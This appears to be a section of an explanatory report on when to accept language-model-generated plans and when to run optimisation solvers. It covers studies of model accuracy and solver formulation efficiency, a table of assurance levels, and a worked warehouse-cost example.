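Many decisions don't need an optimal plan. A delivery firm that has to load its vans by 7 a.m. can't use a perfect schedule that arrives at noon. Exact methods also often fail to finish. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex's solver programs returned no usable answer for 21% of instances, mostly because they ran out of time. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3 Pro wrote valid plans for dozens of tasks that an optimal planner couldn't solve within a minute.

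Models can also produce good solutions without a solver. Peran and colleagues describe a fairly small model, trained for the purpose, whose answers to seven kinds of NP-hard problem were 1% to 8% worse than the optimum. They also mention that Google's computing clusters use a scheduling rule that its AlphaEvolve system discovered. When the requirements are too vague to write as constraints, asking a model directly may be the only practical option.

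*OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 became much less accurate as problems grew when they reasoned only in text, but stayed accurate or lost little when they wrote code for a solver. The drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the text-only plans were too poor to use, because the study counted an answer as correct only if its value was within 0.1% of the optimum. A plan 3% above the optimum counted as a failure, although many users would accept it.

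An exact search may time out because the formulation is inefficient, not because the problem is too hard. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from 11 models with expert ones on 561 tasks. For every model, most of the programs that gave the correct value took longer to solve than the expert's. In one case, GPT-5.5's formulation needed about 236 times as much solver time. It can be worth asking a specialist for a better formulation before giving up on a proof.

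### Choosing a level of assurance

The right level depends on how much a better plan could save, how often people will use the plan and how easily they can change it later. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Write down the requirements and check that the plan meets all of them. Use a program such as VAL if a formal description exists.
2. Estimate how much a better plan could save over all the times the plan will be used. If this is less than the cost of looking for one, use the plan.
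3. Otherwise, check the formulation and run a solver for a limited time. Convert the remaining gap into money and compare it with the cost of continuing.
4. Run the search to the end if even a small gap matters, or if someone needs to know that no plan exists.
5. Obtain a certificate and check it independently if a solver error would be very costly, or if people who don't trust the solver have to accept the result.

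| Level | What the user learns | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Validity check | The plan works | A one-off plan that is cheap and easy to change, such as a day's errands |
| Proved bound on the gap | The plan costs at most a known amount more than necessary | A weekly delivery schedule, where small savings add up but a small excess is acceptable |
| Exact search | No better plan exists, if the solver is correct | A circuit design that a factory will copy millions of times |
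| Independently checked certificate | No better plan exists, even if the solver has bugs | An auction whose losing bidders may challenge the result |

Checking a formulation thoroughly is also more worthwhile when it will be reused. A company that solves the same kind of problem every week can check one formulation and then change only the data. Li and Hai estimate that screening formulations with their tests is worthwhile if using a wrong formulation costs more than about 1.4 times as much as reviewing a warning.

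If a decision is easy to reverse, the user can start with a valid plan and replace it if the solver finds a better one. If it is hard to reverse, checking the formulation is usually more important than closing the last percent of the gap. Paying 1% too much for a warehouse does far less harm than choosing one that can't legally store the company's goods.

#### A million-dollar decision

Suppose a company asks a language model which warehouses to open, and the best possible plan would cost $1 million a year. In ConstraintBench, the median gap between feasible answers to such problems and the optimum was 9.41%. A plan with that gap would cost the company about $94,000 a year more than the best plan.

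The company knows what its own plan costs but not how much a better one would save, so it has to decide whether to look for one without knowing the gap. If writing and checking a formulation and running a solver would cost $5,000, doing so is worthwhile when the chance of saving $94,100 is more than about 5% (5,000/94,100). For a one-off decision that costs $1,000, the same percentage gap is worth only $94, and a validity check is enough. If the company makes that $1,000 decision every week and can reuse the formulation at almost no cost, the $5,000 pays for itself in a little over a year.

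In the million-dollar case, suppose the solver runs for an hour and finds a plan that costs $1,010,000, with a proved lower bound of $995,000. That plan already saves the company $84,100 a year, and no other plan can save more than $15,000 a year beyond that. If the company can change warehouses every year, it might reasonably stop there. If it is about to sign ten-year leases, the remaining gap could be worth up to $150,000, which would justify running the solver for longer and paying a second person to check the formulation first.
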